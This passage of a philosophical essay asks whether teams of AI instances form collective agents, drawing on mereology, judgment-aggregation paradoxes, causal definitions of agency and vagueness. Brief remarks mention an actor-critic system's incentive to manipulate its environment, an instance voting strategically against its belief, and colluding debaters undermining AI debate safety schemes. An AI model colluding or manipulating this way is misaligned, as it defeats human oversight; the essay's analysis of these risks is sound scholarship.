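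Hawley had answered an earlier version of this objection. Breyer's arm is not a *member* of the court, because it has no vote, but it may still be a part. It would be odd to ask how many arms are parts of the Supreme Court, but "eighteen" would be a better answer than "none". On her view every member is a part, but a part has to meet further conditions to be a member, and these vary from group to group. London's Institute of Philosophy admits university departments as members, but under its rules a professor in a member department is not automatically a member. Likewise, if one of the ten instances launches a helper, the laboratory's configuration determines whether the helper gets a vote on the review board.

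This seems to be a good answer, because membership can fail to be transitive even if it always involves a transitive relation. But the objection does show a limitation of fusions. If instances are hardware, the fusion of the ten instances is also the fusion of all their chips, and nothing about the fusion itself identifies the instances as its members. A condition for agency that mentions members therefore has to specify which parts are members.

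### A further object

In *What are groups?*, Ritchie takes groups to be realizations of structures. A structure has nodes, or places, defined by their functions, and it is realized when something occupies each of them. She argues that groups are not fusions, sets, aggregates or mere pluralities, because each of these lacks at least one of six features that a theory of groups should capture. In *How Individuals Constitute Group Agents*, Harris (2019) develops a related view on which individuals constitute a group of a certain kind by having the structure characteristic of that kind.

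On a view like this, the team and the board can be two objects because the ten instances realize two structures. The conflict over the electrolyte paper is then an ordinary disagreement between two agents, which we can describe without adding "as the team" or "as the board". Replacing an instance is harder to account for. According to Collins, Harris objects that Ritchie's structures do not allow for changes in members or roles. Collins, who combines structures with parthood, answers that realized structures at different times are the same organization if the later one descends from the earlier one in the right way.

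But now it matters again whether the group exists. Suppose the team has ten roles and the engineers are still filling them. On Ritchie's condition, there is no team until they fill the tenth, and presumably there is none whenever an instance is down for maintenance. Collins requires only that people occupy "enough" of the roles, and lets the organization's decision-making procedure determine how many that is. If the procedure sets a quorum of six, an object comes into existence when the sixth instance takes up its role. If it sets no number, there will be borderline cases. There may be some even with a quorum, since it can be unclear whether an instance that has read half its instructions occupies its role yet.

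Universalism about fusions doesn't help here. Ignoring pieces of instances and the memory files, ten instances with no shared hardware have 1,023 fusions. If the team is a further object, there are at least 1,024 things. So if it is vague whether the structure is realized, the sentence "there are exactly 1,023 things" is indeterminate, which is the result the argument from vagueness was supposed to rule out. Castillo-Gamboa's *The Argument from Determinate Vagueness* describes that argument as forcing a choice between two radical views. Someone who accepts the argument should expect a similar choice about constituted groups: either there are none, or there are far more than we thought.

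Sider develops the second option, starting from a case of Castillo-Gamboa's in which something interrupts a bank customer halfway through signing the document that would open an account. It would be odd to say that there is now an account that vaguely exists. But unrestricted composition offers no range of alternatives to choose from, since a bank account doesn't seem to be made of the customer and the paper. Sider therefore needs a principle that generates objects from facts:

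*Constitutional plenitude* is the thesis that every true fundamental proposition constitutes the existence of an object, and that different propositions constitute the existence of different objects.

"Constitutes" here relates propositions, not material objects such as a statue and its clay. The proposition that there is a female fox constitutes the proposition that there is a vixen, because the second truth is nothing over and above the first. The two propositions are therefore true in exactly the same circumstances. A *fundamental* proposition is, roughly, one we could state by talking only about fundamental objects and their fundamental properties and relations.

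The restriction to fundamental propositions prevents a paradox. Suppose the principle covered every truth, and let *p* be the proposition that there is nothing whose existence *p* constitutes. If *p* is true, then by the principle *p* constitutes the existence of something, so *p* is false. If *p* is not true, then there is something whose existence *p* constitutes, but that thing can exist only if *p* is true, so *p* is true.

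Suppose the customer's signature has twelve letters and the interruption comes after the seventh. There is an object whose existence consists in the customer's having written at least five letters, and another for at least seven, but none for all twelve. (This pretends that letters are fundamental, as Sider pretends that people and documents are.) Each of these objects definitely exists or definitely doesn't. The only unsettled question is whether "the bank account" refers to any of them. Similarly, there is one object for the fact that instances fill at least six of the team's roles, and another for the fact that they fill at least seven. It may be indeterminate which of them, if any, is "the team".

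Sider also shows how the same things can underlie several objects. The same ten instances staff the team and the board, but staffing the team is a different relation from staffing the board, and each relation has its own object. In any possible situation, the object's parts are whatever instances stand in that relation, so the team could have had different members from the board.

Such an object's properties depend on the proposition behind it and on further facts. In Sider's simplified example, an object is a bank account if its proposition is that somebody signed something, and it is a checking account if the signer also ticked a certain box. Being an agent would resemble being a checking account. The fact that ten instances fill ten roles would be enough for the object to exist. The question is again whether the predicate "agent" applies to it, and that would depend on what else the instances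 do.

This view has significant drawbacks. It implies that there is an object for every fundamental truth, including the truth that a certain particle in Lyon has the same charge as a certain particle in Osaka. It also requires us to give up standard mereology's rule that the same parts make up only one thing, at least if the instances count as parts of both the team and the board. And if we understand mountains in the same way as bank accounts, the familiar contrast between them is shallow. A mountain exists because some atoms stand in one relation, and an account exists because the atoms of the signer and the document stand in another. We call only the first atoms "parts", but Sider finds no deeper difference. If he is right, the dispute between Hawley and Berrutti Bartesaghi is largely about which of many similar relations we should use the word "part" for.

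A universalist might treat only social groups in this way and regard ordinary fusions as more robust additions to the world. Sider sees two difficulties with this. First, it is hard to draw a boundary between the two sorts of object without making it vague or arbitrary. Second, if facts about fusions are not constituted by facts about atoms, parthood looks like a fundamental relation. It should then be contingent whether some atoms have a fusion, just as it is contingent whether a ring of atoms has another atom at its center, and universalism might be true of our data centers only by luck. The second difficulty also affects the simpler view that the team is a fusion.

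### The instances together

We often say things of several objects together without treating them as one object. If the students surrounded the building, no student did it alone, and the sentence doesn't seem to mention a further thing, the fusion of the students, that did it for them. Philosophers call this plural predication. Writing the ten instances as *xx* again, we can leave their fusion out and say only:

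the xx are together an agent

This does not entail that the instances compose anything. Someone who believes composition is restricted can therefore ask whether it is true while doubting that the ten instances have a fusion. A nihilist can ask the same about the simples in the laboratory's machines.

This approach is attractive mainly because it requires so little metaphysics, but it still has the problem of the two groups. The team's members are also the board's members, so whatever is true of the team's members together is true of the board's members together. If the team's members want to publish on Friday, so do the board's. To distinguish the two groups, we again have to add "as the team" or "as the board", or else include the memory files among the things we are talking about. Replacing an instance is also awkward, because ten instances had the aim on Tuesday and a slightly different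 ten have it on Thursday, but on this account no single thing had it throughout.

Some philosophers think an agent has to be one thing. *What kinds of groups are group agents?* argues that a group agent must be an individual, distinct from its environment and from other systems. It explains individuality by a kind of autonomy, in which the processes that make up the system actively produce and sustain it, and the system runs down or fails if any of them stops. A defender of plural predication could accept much of this, because several things can sustain one another whether or not they compose something.

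Van Inwagen makes a stronger demand in his later book *Material Beings* (1990). He denies that chairs exist, and he thinks simples can together do everything we credit a chair with, such as holding somebody up. But he denies that simples can think together in that way. He holds that thinking requires a single thinker, and this is partly why he believes that people exist in addition to simples. If agency requires thought, then on his view "the xx are together an agent" could be true only if the xx composed a thinker.

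The demand for a single thinker is plausible in one's own case, since it is hard to believe that "I" refers to a crowd. It is less clear why the aim-directed behavior people have in mind when they call a software system an agent should require one. The demand also gives no special reason to doubt collective agents. Since van Inwagen believes in no composite objects except living things, he would have to say that an instance spread over several chips does not exist or think either. A universalist can accept the demand, because there is always a fusion to be the single thinker.

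Denying composition also solves less than one might hope. Karen Bennett argued in *Composition, Colocation, and Metaontology* (2009) that difficulties raised for one side of the composition dispute tend to arise for the other too. Believers in composite objects face the problem of the many, which is that where there seems to be one cloud, countless overlapping collections of droplets have an equal claim to make it up. Nihilists don't have to say which composite is the cloud, but they still have to account for all those collections being arranged in much the same cloudlike way. The same problem arises in the laboratory, where a universalist has to ask whether the agent is the fusion that includes the memory file or the one that also includes the half-loaded replacement, while a nihilist has to ask whether the simples in the file and the replacement are among those acting together.

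This suggests a weaker premise for the five-step argument. If some instances make up a collective agent, then either their fusion is an agent (perhaps together with some files, and perhaps only in a certain role), or the instances together are an agent, or an object they constitute is an agent. In the first case, unrestricted composition guarantees that the fusion exists, and the only question is whether it is an agent. In the second, no further object needs to exist, so we can ask whether the instances together are an agent even if unrestricted composition is false. In the third, unrestricted composition doesn't guarantee that the constituted object exists, so only someone who also accepts constitutional plenitude can move on to whether it is an agent. A skeptic who says that a well-organized team of instances is not an agent because *there is no such thing* therefore has to hold that group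 agents are constituted objects and reject constitutional plenitude. The skeptic must then either deny that there are any constituted groups, including human ones, or accept that some come into existence at an arbitrary point or exist only vaguely.

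## What a collection must do to count as an agent

We still need to know what it takes for the word "agent" to apply, whether to a fusion, a constituted object or several instances together. Most proposed conditions are of two kinds. The first kind requires an agent to have something like beliefs and desires, and to act on them. A group can fail such a condition even if all its members are sensible. The second kind requires only that we can predict a thing's behavior by supposing that it pursues a goal. Such a condition has to be stated carefully, because almost anything can meet a careless version.

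### Beliefs, desires and action

List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, defines an intentional agent as an entity that meets at least three conditions:

- some of its states represent the world, as beliefs do;
- others motivate it, as desires and goals do;
- it can act on its surroundings, using its beliefs to pursue its goals.

Someone who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some and goes to get it meets all three conditions. The definition builds on a 2011 book by List and the philosopher Philip Pettit. According to *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016), they took the conditions to be necessary and jointly sufficient.

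A collection does not need a brain to count as an agent. Shussett explains in *Group Agency* that List and Pettit judge whether something has beliefs and desires by how it interacts with its surroundings, not by what it is made of. So the research team's memory file could hold some of the team's beliefs, such as that a certain electrolyte is stable, and some of its goals, such as publishing by Friday. These entries would count as beliefs and goals only because the instances act on them, so entries in a file that no instance ever opened would not count.

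List argues that not all talk of what a group believes is metaphor. He points out that economists explain what firms do by treating them as rational agents, and that scholars of international relations do the same with states. If we can't explain a group's behavior without treating it as an agent, he argues, we have a provisional reason to think it is one. He adds that this reason doesn't extend to the pedestrians who happen to be on a street, because treating them as one agent explains nothing more. It also doesn't extend to villagers who cooperate on a public good, since we can explain what they do by what each of them wants. The tester and the menu translator are clearly like the pedestrians, and the writer and the tester could easily turn out to be like the villagers.

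*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* describes a long-running objection from the philosopher Manuel Velasquez. He holds that only individual people have real intentions, because each has a conscious mind to hold them, and that groups have intentions only in an "as-if" sense. If he is right, the objection probably applies to a single AI instance as much as to a group of them, so it gives no reason to accept the instances as agents but reject the group.

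### A vote that contradicts itself

Suppose three instances review a change to the payment module. The software company wants to adopt the change if and only if it fixes a certain bug (call this *p*) and breaks nothing else (*q*). The instances vote on each claim and on the conjunction:

| | *p*: it fixes the bug | *q*: it breaks nothing else | *p* and *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance 1 | yes | yes | yes |
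| Instance 2 | yes | no | no |
| Instance 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each instance is consistent. But if the group believes whatever most instances accept, the group believes that the change fixes the bug and that the change breaks nothing else, but denies that the change does both.

The fusion of the three therefore has trouble with List's third condition. It has states that look like beliefs, and it may have a clear goal, but we cannot say what acting on those beliefs would involve, because the first two support adopting the change and the third supports rejecting it. People also contradict themselves and are still agents, but a person who notices a contradiction can usually give up one of the beliefs. A group that only takes a majority vote on each question has no way to do this.

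Legal scholars had already noticed this pattern in courts, where most of the judges may find that there was a valid contract, and most may find that the defendant breached it, while most also find the defendant not liable. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. No procedure for turning individual judgments into group judgments can meet all of these conditions:

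- *Universal domain*: it works for every combination of consistent individual judgments.
- *Collective rationality*: the group's judgments are consistent, and for each claim the group accepts either the claim or its negation.
- *Anonymity*: it makes no difference who cast which vote.
- *Systematicity*: the group's view of a claim depends only on the votes on that claim, and in the same way for every claim.

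The case of three voters shows why. Anonymity and systematicity together imply that only the number of votes for a claim matters. In the table, *p*, *q* and "not both *p* and *q*" each have two supporters, so the group must accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, it must accept their negations, "not *p*", "not *q*" and "both *p* and *q*", which also contradict each other.

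### What the group can do about it

To avoid this, a group must give up at least one of the four conditions. Giving up anonymity could mean letting one instance decide everything. Giving up universal domain means relying on the members never to disagree in the way that causes the problem, which may be reasonable if they are copies of one model with the same information. The group could also take a view only when everyone agrees, but in the example it would then have no view on any of the three claims.

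Most practical repairs give up systematicity. The group can take what List and Pettit call the premise-driven approach, voting on *p* and on *q* and letting the conclusion follow, in which case it adopts the change. Or it can vote only on the conclusion and take no view of the premises, in which case it rejects the change.

*Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (2026) describes a more general method from Peleg and Zamir. The group takes the questions in a fixed order and votes on each one unless its earlier answers already settle it. If our three instances start with *p* and *q*, they accept both and so have to accept the conjunction. If they start with the conjunction, they reject it, then accept whichever of *p* and *q* comes next and have to reject the other. The group is consistent every time, but what it believes depends on the order somebody chose for the questions.

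These repairs also separate the group's view from its members' views. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety device. They will do so if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss is bearable. Each employee doubts a different one of these premises, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But a majority accepts each premise, so a premise-driven group makes a sacrifice that none of its members supports. Asking the members whether they favor the sacrifice therefore doesn't tell us what the group will do. This is a better reason for treating the group as an agent than the fact that its members cooperate.

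The group also needs a memory. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defense. When it votes in September on whether to cut other spending, it has to take both earlier decisions into account or revise one of them. A group of AI instances that starts afresh with each task could be consistent within each task but contradict itself across tasks.

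Repairs such as the premise-driven approach can be manipulated. Instance 2 can block a change it thinks harmful by voting "no" on *p* even though it believes *p*, which then loses by two votes to one. Dietrich and List (2026) show in *Collective intelligence through aggregation* that many methods of combining judgments are open to this kind of manipulation. They mention combining the inputs of several AI agents as one case where such methods are needed.

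Carol Rovane, whose view Shussett contrasts with List and Pettit's, holds that a group agent must be able to criticize itself and to deliberate as a whole from its own point of view. For her, a fixed agenda with a consistency check would not be enough. Pettit (2023) later distinguished five elements of group agency, including authorizing a voice to speak for the group and having a capacity for commitment. Fewer fusions will qualify as agents if we add such requirements.

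### Agency as best response

The second family avoids the question of where a group's beliefs are located. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts a definition from Kenton and colleagues, on which agents are roughly systems that would change their policy if they knew their decisions affected the world differently. A good tester that learned the company was ignoring its bug reports, for example, would probably start reporting in some other way, whereas a thermometer responds to heat the same way whatever we use its readings for.

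In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Frederik Jørgensen, Sebastian Weichwald and Lewis Hammond make this idea precise and extend it to groups. They start with a causal model, in which some variables record what happens and others record the rules that produce it. The tester's decision to run a certain test is a variable of the first kind, and its policy, which determines what it does in each situation, is one of the second. Their definition of an agent has three parts.

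1. A *utility function* U assigns a number to every possible outcome.
2. A *rationality relation* R specifies, for each context *c*, which policies would be rational for something with that utility function. (A context is a full setting of all the other rules in the model, including other agents' policies.)
3. A policy variable is an *(R, U)-agent* if, in every context, the policy it takes is one of the rational ones.

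Their main example of a rationality relation is *best response*. A policy *s* is a best response in context *c* if no other policy gives a higher expected utility while everything in *c* stays fixed:

R(c) = the policies *s* that maximize E[U | s, c]

The phrase "in every context" means that the tester must do what would maximize the number of bugs found, both in the actual case and in cases where the writer writes differently or the tests work differently.

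So far, this applies to a single decision-maker. To say when several agents count as one, Jørgensen and colleagues compare a detailed model of the members with a simpler model that has a single agent in their place. They need a translation from the first to the second, which covers both what happens and any changes that someone might make to the rules. The simpler model is an *abstraction* of the detailed one if two routes always lead to the same result:

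- make a change in the detailed model, let the members settle on their policies, and translate what happens;
- translate the change first, make it in the simpler model, and let the single agent respond.

The results must also match when nobody makes any change. If they match throughout, and the simpler model's single decision-maker is an agent in the sense just defined, we can treat the members as a collective agent.

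Even agents with exactly the same goal can fail this test. Suppose the writer and the tester must each use either an old or a new file format. The outcome is worth 1 to each of them if both use the old format, 2 if both use the new one, and 0 if they differ. When both are using the old format, neither gains by switching alone, so they may never switch. A single agent controlling both choices would pick the new format. The detailed model therefore has two stable results while the simpler one has only one, and the abstraction fails. It succeeds if each assumes that the other will respond to its choice in the best way, because both then choose the new format. So whether a shared goal makes two instances into one agent can depend on how they reason about each other.

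In the actor-critic example, by contrast, the whole pursues a goal that neither part has. Actor-critic algorithms are a common type of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act from rewards. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and its only aim is to predict accurately. The actor picks the action with the highest *predicted* reward. Suppose one action earns the reward 30% of the time and another 60%. An accurate critic predicts 0.3 and 0.6, and the actor picks the second. If we then change the environment so that the first action succeeds 80% of the time, the critic's prediction rises to 0.8 and the actor switches. The system behaves as a single agent pursuing the actual reward would. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the model with this single agent is an abstraction of the one with the actor and the critic. This explains why such a system can have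 an incentive to manipulate its environment even when a standard analysis of each part finds none.

### Five countries voting on pollution

Real groups will rarely match a single agent exactly, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how close some simulated groups come. Their simulation has 1,000 citizens in five countries, and each country votes on how much to pollute. Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution up to a point and suffer from the world total. A citizen's utility is aq − bq² − dQ², where *q* is the country's pollution, Q is the world's, and *a*, *b* and *d* vary from person to person.

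To treat a country as an agent is to suppose that it has a utility function of the same form, with its own coefficients A, B and D, and that it makes a best response to the other countries. Its pollution is then

q = α/2 − δQ, where α = A/B and δ = D/B.

Jørgensen and colleagues changed how much the citizens valued pollution, as a tax or a publicity campaign might. They trained a neural network on 1,000 such changes to work out the new α for each country, and tested it on 500 others. Their baseline prediction was that pollution would stay at its original level. The errors below are mean absolute errors in the pollution levels, summed over the five countries.

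| Voting mechanism | Error of the agent model | Error of the baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

In the VCG (Vickrey–Clarke–Groves) mechanism, citizens report their preferences, payments make it worthwhile to report them honestly, and the country picks the pollution level with the highest total utility for its citizens. The baseline error of 1.254 is how far pollution typically moved when preferences changed, and the agent model accounted for nearly all of this movement. We knew beforehand that it could, because a sum of functions of the form aq − bq² − dQ² also has that form, so the country exactly fits the definition of an agent. The model's error of 0.062 therefore comes only from estimating the country's aims, and the VCG result is best seen as a check on the method.

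Median voting is the more informative case. The country adopts the middle one of the levels that its citizens want, and nothing guarantees that this will look like the choice of a single agent. The error of 0.142 is more than twice the VCG figure but only about a ninth of the baseline. So a country that votes this way behaves very nearly as if it had stable aims of its own. (How small the error must be for the country to count as an agent is a further question, and any answer will leave borderline cases.)

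With a random dictator, each country draws one citizen by lot and follows that person's preferences. Under this rule, the agent model did worse than the baseline in all five countries, even though Jørgensen and colleagues had helped it by supplying an estimate of δ. Both errors are large because pollution depends heavily on who wins the draw, which neither prediction takes into account. The figures don't support treating the country as an agent with lasting aims of its own. They don't rule out a better translation either, and Jørgensen and colleagues describe the result as showing how hard it is to learn one. After any particular draw, however, the country does act exactly like an agent, because it acts as the winning citizen would.

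The random dictator passes the earlier test of consistency. If one of the three instances, drawn by lot, answered all three questions about the software change, the answers would always be consistent. Median voting did well in the simulation, where each country decides only one number, but it can produce contradictions when there are several connected numbers. Dietrich and List give an example in which three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which is the product of the two. Their median estimates are €106,000, 26 million workers and €2,900 billion, but €106,000 times 26 million is €2,756 billion. Averaging fails in the same way. A group can therefore meet either of the two families of conditions while failing the other.

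The low errors are also limited evidence that the countries are agents. The network receives information about all 1,000 citizens and can give each country any α, and we can reproduce any pollution levels by setting α = 2(q + δQ) for each country. The assumption that countries are agents therefore rules out no pattern of pollution by itself, and a network that could predict pollution in some other way could express its predictions as claims about what the countries want. A stricter test would let each country's α depend only on what happened to its own citizens.

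### Making agency too cheap

This is a mild case of a more general danger. If a utility function gives every outcome the same number, every policy maximizes expected utility, so every policy variable is a best-response agent with that utility function. By this standard, even a rock is an agent. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) gives some less extreme examples, such as a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees and so has the "goal" of doing that.

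A definition of agency this weak would be useless to a universalist. If every fusion whose behavior we can model is an agent with respect to some utility function, then being an agent, like existing, does not distinguish a team from a random assortment. Ten instances, which make up 1,023 objects, could also make up 1,023 agents.

Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge that describing something as an agent with a constant utility function leads to no false predictions but also to no substantial ones. They call an agent *non-trivial* if it follows different policies in at least two contexts, so that it sometimes responds differently to the same inputs. This condition excludes the rock and the broken thermostat.

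The condition also lets them rule out collective agency in some cases. Roughly, if each member of a group follows a fixed policy, whatever the other members' policies are and however the rest of the world works, then the group cannot be a non-trivial agent either. This holds only if the simpler model keeps all the information on which the group's decision depends. Suppose some support instances always answer easy questions and always forward hard ones. If the simpler model records only that a question came in, a rise in the share of hard questions will look like a change of policy, although no instance has changed what it does. Jørgensen and colleagues hope that results like this could help with safety schemes in which AI systems debate each other before a judge, since such schemes may fail if the debaters collude.

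Requiring non-triviality still lets too many things count as agents. The definition allows a constant utility function, and anything that changes its policy for any reason is a non-trivial agent with such a function. This includes a printer whose settings somebody adjusts whenever the office buys different paper. We could also require that the utility function make some policies better than others, but this would not be enough either.

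Suppose the tester always does whatever finds the most bugs, the translator always does whatever makes the menu clearest, and neither affects the other's results. Their combined choices then always maximize the number of bugs found plus a score for the menu's clarity, because each of them maximizes one term without affecting the other. So a model with one agent that makes both choices and pursues this sum predicts exactly what the two of them will do. The utility function isn't constant, and the policy changes with circumstances. This standard surely gets the cases backwards, since it counts the tester and the translator as a collective agent and excludes the writer and the tester, who share a goal but can get stuck on the old file format.

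One possible remedy is to consider more kinds of change. If the tester and the translator had to compete for the same chips, a single agent pursuing the sum would give the chips to whichever task gained more from them, but each of the two would try to get as many as it could, so the single-agent model would make false predictions. This seems like the right kind of test, because an agent with two goals must be able to trade one off against the other. But somebody has to decide that the model should cover competition for chips, even if the two instances never share any.

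List's argument suggests another remedy, which is to require that treating the group as an agent explain something we could not explain as well otherwise. The sum of bugs and menu clarity explains nothing that the two separate goals don't. A premise-driven committee that reaches a conclusion all its members reject is a better candidate. But someone who knew every vote and the rules could explain that conclusion without attributing beliefs and desires to the committee, so whether it qualifies depends on how strictly we take "could not explain as well". It seems reasonable to require only that describing the group as an agent be much simpler than describing its members and rules, and almost as accurate. By that standard the countries that use median voting have a decent claim to be agents, if they also pass the stricter test.

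### From a variable in a model to an object in the world

Even a perfect abstraction doesn't quite establish that a fusion is an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues define a condition on variables, and a fusion is not a variable. To conclude that a fusion is an agent, we also have to assume that certain variables record what certain instances do, and that the agent is the fusion of those instances.

This assumption is natural for the voting countries, where the simpler model replaces all of a country's citizens with one decision-maker. It is less obvious in the actor-critic example, where the decision that remains in the simpler model corresponds to the actor's decision alone. We can say that the agent is the actor and the critic together, as Jørgensen and colleagues do, or that the agent is the actor and the critic is its tool. The mathematics is the same either way. According to a universalist,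 both the actor and the pair exist, so their existence doesn't settle the matter either.

The ten instances that serve as both a research team and a review board are a harder case. Their decisions about what to submit and what to accept are different variables, so a model could replace the first set with one agent and the second set with another. If both replacements work, there are two agents in the model but, leaving aside the memory files, only one fusion in the laboratory. We then have to either say that one object is an agent in two roles or count the files among the parts, and the causal test gives no basis for choosing.

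### Choosing a frame

Whether a collection counts as an agent therefore depends on which changes we consider, which utility functions we allow and what we include in the agent. Abel and colleagues argue that this kind of dependence is unavoidable. They start from a standard account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals and adapts its behavior in pursuit of them. They argue that each of these four properties depends on a prior commitment, and they call the four commitments together a *reference frame*.

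The dependence on our choices is easiest to see with an agent's boundary. A person may use a stick to feel the way or to hit something, and for some purposes we would count the stick as part of the person. In a program that learns with a neural network, we could count the whole network as the agent, or only its last few layers and treat the rest as environment. The source of action depends on which variables we include, as Kenton and colleagues had already noted about their method for finding agents in a causal model. Whether a system has goals depends on the principle we use to exclude meaningless ones, like a rock's supposed goal of rolling downhill. And whether it adapts depends on which changes in its behavior we count as adapting.

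The last of these matters a great deal for AI instances, whose weights usually stay the same while they work. The same machines running the same programs can be described in two ways. We could say that an instance has one fixed policy, a very long list of what it would write in response to every text it might read. Its policy then never changes, and Jørgensen and colleagues' result implies that no assembly of such instances is a non-trivial agent, however well they work together, and neither is a single instance. Or we could say that an instance adopts a new policy when it reads new instructions or learns that its reports are going unread. The result then doesn't apply, and the assembly may well be an agent.

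It doesn't follow that every answer is equally good. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but they also say it is unclear which principles for choosing one are defensible, and suggest that we might prefer frames that help us predict and explain. They don't define a frame precisely or give a formal proof. And something can be relative to a frame without being a matter of opinion. A passenger's speed is zero relative to the train and 200 kilometers an hour relative to the track, and neither figure depends on what anyone thinks.

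A universalist can readily accept the point about boundaries. Each way of drawing a boundary picks out a different fusion, all of these fusions exist, and we can ask whether each one is an agent. The other three commitments concern what we are asking about an object rather than which object we mean. If Abel and colleagues are right, "is an agent" is incomplete without a reference frame, much as "is moving" is, and two engineers who disagree about whether the payment team is an agent may have different goals or kinds of adaptation in mind. If they agree on a frame and still disagree about the team, they can look at what the instances do.

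## Borderline agents and why vagueness in a predicate is thought harmless

Two engineers can agree on a reference frame and on everything the instances have done, and still be unable to decide whether the payment team is an agent. The team may be a borderline case. Universalists tend not to mind this, because they think a borderline agent is no stranger than a borderline bald man, while an object that only borderline exists would be very strange. They need this contrast because the argument from vagueness works by ruling out borderline cases of composition, and they would gain little by moving the question to the word "agent" if borderline agents caused the same trouble.

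### Ten instances and three meanings

Suppose that ten instances have access to a common memory, which contains a common plan. At first they ignore it, and each makes all its decisions alone. In each later case they take a further 10% of their decisions through the common memory and plan, until in the eleventh case the share reaches 100%. Suppose also that the way people use "agent" leaves exactly three meanings open. A group is an agent if it takes at least 30% of its decisions in this way, or at least 50%, or at least 80%. (This is much cruder than the conditions that List or Jørgensen and colleagues propose, but better conditions would raise the same issue.)

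| Share of decisions taken together | Agent, if the limit is 30%? | Agent, if the limit is 50%? | Agent, if the limit is 80%? | Fusions of the instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | no | no | no | 1,023 |
| 30–40% | yes | no | no | 1,023 |
| 50–70% | yes | yes | no | 1,023 |
| 80–100% | yes | yes | yes | 1,023 |

At 40%, the fusion of all ten instances is an agent on one meaning but not on the other two, so it is a borderline case. The last column is the same in every row because the number of fusions doesn't depend on how the instances make their decisions. Counting the common memory as an eleventh item would raise the number to 2,047 in every row.

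### Why the same treatment fails for "there is"

Sider's first argument against vague quantifiers depends on how easily we drew up that table. We described three candidate meanings of "agent" and said which of them cover the fusion at 40%, without having to decide whether the fusion is an agent. Our description wasn't perfectly exact, since "decision" is also vague. But Sider requires only that the language we use to describe the candidates be precise on the point at issue, and it is, because 40% is clearly more than 30% and less than 50%.

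Now suppose that composition is restricted, and that the 40% case is a borderline case of composition because "there is" is vague. The sentence in question is:

(C) There is something that the ten instances compose.

The treatment of "agent" can't be copied for "there is" in the obvious way. That would mean giving "there is" two precisifications with different domains, only the first of which contains an object that the ten compose. But saying this already implies that there is an object that the ten compose, which is (C). *Against Vague and Unnatural Existence* (Sider 2009) gives the tightest version of this argument. If the explanation is fit to assert, it must be determinately true. It entails (C), so (C) is also determinately true and there was no borderline case to explain.

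Castillo-Gamboa presents the difficulty as a clash between two requirements. Precisifications of "there is" must differ in their domains, so at least one of them leaves something out. But each must also be unrestricted, so none can leave anything out.

The corresponding statement about "agent" causes no such problem. If we say that the first meaning covers the fusion of the ten and the second does not, we imply that the fusion exists, which a universalist already believes, but not that it is an agent.

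Outside a made-up example, nobody can state the exact candidate meanings, or precisifications, of "agent" either, but that doesn't seem to show that the word is exact. In an earlier paper, *Four Dimensionalism*, Sider notes that "person" and "table" are surely vague even though their precisifications are hard to state, so he warns against concluding that a predicate is exact merely because we can't think of its precisifications. This reply doesn't extend to "there is". A long enough description in the vocabulary of physics would presumably give a precisification of "person", whereas the usual kind of description for "there is" contradicts the claim it is meant to explain, however many words we have.

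Sider considers three options that the argument leaves a defender of vague existence. One is to insist that "there is" has precisifications but decline to describe them, which does nothing to make the vagueness intelligible. Another is to describe the world in a language about stuff, like water or gold, instead of things. Sider suspects that an adequate stuff language would need its own counterparts of "there is" and "part", and that the same argument would apply to that language too.

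The remaining option is to translate whole sentences. Suppose that there is an exact scale for how firmly objects hold together, that *a* and *b* score 0.8, and that 0.8 is a borderline score for composing something. Sider gives two possible translations of "Something consists of *a* and *b*":

- Some object, any two parts of which hold together to at least degree 0.9, consists of *a* and *b*.
- *a* and *b* hold together to at least degree 0.7.

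The first translation is false and the second is true, so we have two truth values without mentioning domains. Sider objects that the second translation isn't a more exact version of the original, because it isn't about a third object. There is also no obvious method for translating all the other sentences containing "there is".

This complaint is weaker than the argument about domains. David Liebesman and Matti Eklund replied with the example of "or". If "or" is unsettled between "one or both" and "one but not both", we can spell out the second meaning only by saying "A or B, and not both", which also changes the form of the sentence. Sider thinks that his complaint survives once he refines it, but he says that he might not bet his house on it, or even his bicycle. He also admits that it fails if there are many candidate meanings for "there is" and none of them is more natural than the rest.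 *How To Precisify Quantifiers* (2011) offers a different reply, a partial implicit definition of "there is" that in effect sets a required degree of connectedness among an object's parts. (An implicit definition gives the meaning of a word by laying down how to use it, as the rules of chess do for "bishop".)

By Sider's own account, his argument shows at most that the precisifications of "there is", if it has any, are not rival domains. It does not prove that "there is" cannot be vague. Even so, "there is" differs from "agent", because the ordinary model of vagueness works for "agent" without special devices.

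### A vague sentence that begins with "there is"

At 40%, it is indeterminate whether there is a collective agent among the ten instances. This can look like vague existence, since the sentence is about what there is. Written out for the fusion of all ten, it says:

∃x(x is the fusion of the ten ∧ x is an agent)

Castillo-Gamboa explains how a single vague word can make a whole sentence vague. We precisify a sentence by combining precisifications of its words. Here "∃", "fusion" and "and" have one each and "agent" has three, so the sentence has three, and "∃" means the same in all of them. At 40%, the sentence is true if the limit for "agent" is 30%, and false if the limit is 50% or 80%.

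We can check whether the vagueness is in the predicate. If it is, then by the reasoning Noonan applied to "fusion", there must be a thing of which it is indeterminate whether *it* is an agent. Here that thing is the fusion of the ten. Sider likewise allows that some molecules may definitely have a fusion that is a borderline case of a person.

Vague existence would be different. Korman, who believes in it, thinks it can be vague what exists without there being any particular thing whose existence is vague. That may be coherent, but then in a borderline case there is nothing to point to and ask about.

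### Degrees, dimensions and blurred edges

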